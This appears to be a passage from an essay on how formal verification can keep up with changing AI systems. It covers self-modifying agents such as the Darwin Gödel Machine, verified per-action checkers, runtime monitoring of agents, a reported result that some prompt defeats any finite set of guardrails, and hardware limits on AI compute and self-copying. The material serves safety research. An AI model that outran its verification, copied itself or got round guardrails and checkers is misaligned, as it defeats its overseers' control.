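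On the way to its best SWE-bench agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine twice produced an agent that scored lower than its parent. It kept these weaker agents in its archive, and later versions built on them. A Gödel machine could not have followed this path, because it changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial.

A test of this size can measure average performance but is bad at finding rare failures. If a modification introduces a dangerous mistake on one task in 1,000, the chance that 200 independent tests miss it is 0.999^200, or 82%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting only for benchmark scores might introduce vulnerabilities, and that the loop could amplify misalignment over many generations. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour.

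The agents couldn't modify the language model, the archive or the method of choosing parents. Later systems leave less fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is meant to get closer to Schmidhuber's ideal by judging an agent together with its descendants. This improves the search, but it still relies on test results.

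Zhang and colleagues also suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would be a good candidate for a proof, because self-modification would never change it.

### Proving properties of the model itself

Proofs about the weights face the limits described in the previous section, and at least one advocate of formal methods has given up on them. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the approach a "nonstarter". It cites the work on compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, even for a toy task. At that rate, a model 100 times as wide would need almost a million times as much computation.

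Verification can probably cope with frequent change in small networks that do narrow jobs, since verifiers already handle the aircraft advisory networks completely. A team that retrains one of those can run the verifier again overnight. For a general-purpose language model, nobody has a specification of good behaviour to verify it against. Better computers would make each re-proof faster, but they wouldn't supply that specification.

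### Checking each action

Developers can put a verified checker between a model and the world instead of proving that the model always acts safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that must prove that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within that world model. Of the several ways the paper discusses to combine these parts, the one that copes best with retraining is to check each action or plan as the AI proposes it, as CompCert's checker does with each register allocation.

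Here is a small example. An AI controls the water in a tank, which must stay between 10 and 90 litres. Each minute, it can add or remove up to 5 litres, and leaks and rain can change the level by up to 2 litres either way. The checker allows an action only if:

`12 ≤ current level + change ≤ 88`

The next level is then always between 10 and 90, regardless of leaks and rain. If the checker rejects an action, a simple fallback moves the level towards the middle. Even at 10 litres, the fallback can satisfy the rule by adding 2 litres. So every safe state has at least one allowed action, and the tank stays safe forever.

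The AI doesn't appear in this theorem, so its developers can retrain it every night, replace it, or let it rewrite itself without anyone having to repair a proof.

A change to the world model, however, can make the property false. Suppose a wetter climate means that rain and leaks can change the level by 4 litres. The limits become 14 and 86, and the fallback still works, because at 10 litres it can add 4. If the engineers proved the theorem for any disturbance up to 5 litres, they only have to change a number. But if the disturbance can reach 6 litres, the property no longer holds, because the fallback would have to add 6 and the pump can add only 5. The engineers then need a bigger pump or a weaker specification.

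The proof also doesn't show that the rain stays within the limit or that the sensor is accurate. And the checker could reject everything the AI proposes, just as CompCert's checker could reject every allocation from a bad register allocator.

Language model agents are much harder to check than a tank. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents may do. It finds that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature approach and the only one shown to work in production. But its guarantees cover only the next step or a short sequence of steps. Checking one step at a time keeps the tank safe permanently because every safe state has a safe next action, but few tasks for an office assistant have that property.

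The survey also describes a "verifier tax". In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, an agent changing a customer's flight might cancel the old booking, which the rules allow, and then try to buy a ticket over its spending limit. The checker would correctly block the purchase, leaving the customer without a flight.

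Someone also has to write the rules that the checker enforces. The survey found that when language models translate ordinary requirements into formal ones, the syntax is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong. A checker can then enforce the wrong rule without error, and each revision of the rules could introduce another such mistake.

A recent result suggests that revisions of this kind won't stop. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that extends Gödel's reasoning to guardrails, the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. According to NIST, the proof implies that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI disregard them. The agency concludes that operators should continuously monitor and update their systems.

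The tank's checker is less exposed to this problem, because no prompt can alter its arithmetic. But a checker enforces only the rules in its specification. If attackers keep finding harmful actions that the rules allow, developers have to change the specification each time, and AI provers save the least human work on that kind of change.

### Verifying only the surrounding software

The last option is to verify the ordinary software and hardware around a model. A proof that a server keeps two customers' data apart needn't depend on the weights of the model it runs. New weights with the same architecture then require no new proof, although a new architecture or processor might.

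ARIA, a British government research agency, now funds work of this kind through Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple set up to pursue the more ambitious ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the programme issued a call in 2026 for teams to build security-critical components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their key properties. The programme expects AI to do much of the work, reasoning that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" because a proof checker examines the result.

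One of the funded projects, Keystone, is building verified software for serving language models to users. Many customers' queries can run on the same graphics processor, so a failure to isolate them could leak private data, and a crash could cut off all of those customers. Isolation and freedom from crashes are much closer to what seL4's developers proved than to a guarantee that a model is honest.

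Serving software also changes often, as developers look for ways to make models cheaper to run. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives a rough idea of what this could mean for larger systems. It uses seL4 as its reference and assumes that proof effort grows with the square of code size:

`person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)²`

By this formula, adding 1,000 lines to a verified system takes 4.2 person-years if the system has 10,000 lines, and about 40 if it has 100,000. This estimate is as rough as the earlier extrapolation from seL4's proof, but it suggests keeping the verified part small.

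The same article gives three to ten times as the most plausible range for AI speed-ups over the next few years. That range already looks too low for simple properties, given that Anthropic has published no-crash proofs for 123 libraries.

Another way to limit proof maintenance is to stop changing the software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that could protect trained models against the most capable national intelligence services. They would have strict partitions, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols between the partitions. The report lists "fixed software" among the operational constraints. This would make the proofs easier to keep valid, but operators would have to go without new features and find a safe way to install urgent fixes.

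None of this constrains the content of the model's answers. A verified server delivers a harmful answer as reliably as a helpful one.

### A budget for updates

Whether a team can keep up with changes depends on a simple inequality:

`changes per year × share that break the proof × person-years per repair ≤ number of people`

If each repair takes one person-year, five people can keep up with five breaking changes a year. If the model is retrained weekly and every retraining breaks the proof, the team has 52 repairs a year and can spend five person-weeks on each. If only one retraining in ten breaks the proof, it can spend almost a person-year on each repair.

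An average repair cost can be misleading, because the seL4 record ranges from a few days to more than a year. Here is a made-up year for a team of five, using repair times close to those for seL4 and 220 working days per person:

| Kind of change | Changes in the year | Days per repair | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Independent feature | 20 | 5 | 100 |
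| Change that breaks central invariants | 4 | 220 | 880 |
| All changes | 124 | – | 1,230 |

The team has 1,100 days, so it can't keep up. Refusing one of the four big changes brings the total down to 1,010 days. The team would have to refuse 88 local optimisations to save as much time. Upkeep therefore depends more on which changes a team accepts than on how many.

The proposals require very different amounts of proof work. With the tank's checker, weekly retraining breaks no proofs, so the team needs nobody for repairs until the rules or the world model change. If the world model changed every month and each change broke the proof, five people would have about five person-months for each repair. A system that modifies itself as often as the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce around 2,000 versions a year. If people had to prove each one, the same five would have about half a person-day per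 version.

Someone also has to pay the five people. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that everyone benefits when widely used open-source software is verified, but the maintainers bear most of the cost. The same is true each time the proof has to be repaired.

### Computation instead of staff

If AI agents do the repairs, the budget has the same form:

`changes per year × share that break the proof × agent-hours per repair ≤ agents × 8,760`

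The earlier rough estimate for writing a new no-crash proof for one fuzz-test entry point was nearly 1,000 agent-hours. Doing that every week would take about 52,000 agent-hours a year, or six agents running continuously at 8,760 hours each. Doing it for 2,000 versions a year would take about 230 agents. A large AI company could easily afford this, although proving anything more interesting than the absence of crashes would probably take longer.

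*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) gives a more optimistic figure from a real project. Its author used AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions to build and verify a complete system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks. If a change meant redoing everything, the repair would take five person-weeks, which is the time a team of five has for each weekly change.

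The author is a formal-methods specialist and doesn't claim that other people would get the same result. Still, the paper concludes that verification is no longer an overhead, because AI writes code so fast that people can't use it without verification. This seems plausible for new systems, but the paper also notes that changed requirements force people to redo much of the verification, and adding more agents can't take over the human share of that work.

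People's time is therefore a second limit. Suppose one weekly update in ten changes the specification, and a reviewer needs two weeks to check each new version. The reviews would take about ten weeks a year, which one person can manage. If every update changed the specification, they would take 104 weeks, so the team would need two full-time reviewers however many agents it had.

### Throughput and delay

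A team can repair enough proofs each year and still have every proof arrive too late. Suppose a repair takes 1,000 agent-hours, and 200 of those have to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. With 100 agents, the repair takes:

`200 + 800 / 100 = 208 hours, or 8.7 days`

With 1,000 agents, each proof still takes over 200 hours. The team can finish one proof a week by working on two releases at the same time, so its throughput is fine, but each proof arrives 8.7 days after the change.

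If the team deploys each weekly release immediately, users never run a verified version, because the next release replaces each one before its proof is ready. If the team waits for the proof, users always have a verified version, but they get each security fix more than a week late. If proofs were ready two days after release, immediate deployment would leave users with an unverified version for only two days out of seven.

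Human teams have the same difficulty. Five people working on separate year-long repairs might finish all five in a year, but every change would wait a year for its proof. seL4's developers shipped mixed-criticality support long before its proof was complete, and users had to decide whether to run it without the proof.

A delay of 8.7 days is much worse for a self-modifying system. One that produces a version every four hours would be about 50 versions ahead of its proofs. A true Gödel machine can't get ahead of its proofs because it has to finish each proof before it changes. But it would improve far more slowly than a competitor that only runs tests, which creates a strong incentive to skip the proof.

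A checker that examines each action avoids this delay, because its own proof is already complete when a new model arrives. The model can be used immediately, and the only wait is the time it takes to check an action, which for the tank is one addition and two comparisons.

### The dispute over provable safety

In a 2023 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their case relies on AI making proofs inexpensive. Omohundro expects AI systems to produce software with verified safety properties quickly and at little cost, and wants people to prepare by protecting the hardware that AI runs on. Provable hardware protections could let people strictly limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself.

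This part of the proposal should cope well with change, because a limit on computing power applies to any model and chips in use don't change every week. However, it doesn't show that the AI behaves well within the limit, and it relies on the physical chip still matching the design even if somebody tampers with it.

Tegmark's more recent work is about ordinary software. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presents a project, separate from Google DeepMind's, to verify the code behind Signal. People write the specifications, coding agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. People then review the proofs for readability, maintainability and performance. So even Tegmark, a leading optimist about AI-written proofs, still assigns people to upkeep, at least for now. The project's tools list every axiom and every missing step that a proof relies on. Such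 a list might have exposed the unchecked proofs in libcrux much sooner.

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, which examines *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in detail. Dickson compares the proposal to the way structural engineers model the forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances, but points out that the proposal tries to go far beyond this by promising formal safety guarantees.

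An engineer's model of steel stays accurate for decades because steel doesn't change its behaviour in response to a bridge. A world model that covers people, markets or computer attackers would need constant revision, partly because all of these react to what the AI does. Each revision could invalidate the checker's proof, and no proof assistant would detect that a revision was overdue. This objection seems decisive against a single world model that covers everything an advanced AI might do. It is much weaker against narrow models, such as those of the tank or a chip's limit on computing power.

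Omohundro proposes dealing with an uncertain world by proving bounds on the probability of failure instead of certainties. That would help with ordinary randomness, such as how much it rains. But if an attacker chooses the input, past frequencies are a poor guide, and the bound has to hold for the worst input the attacker could choose.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* supports using formal methods to harden infrastructure, but warns that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world. The post compares overall security to Swiss cheese, with several imperfect layers, even if one verified module is solid. On this view, the other layers remain when a proof lapses after an update, so an occasional late repair is more tolerable than it would be if safety depended on a single proof.

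*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, also supports partial coverage. It argues that formal verification can secure a large share of vulnerable components, though it can't eliminate every risk, and that AI coding agents may make verification affordable for many more components. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.
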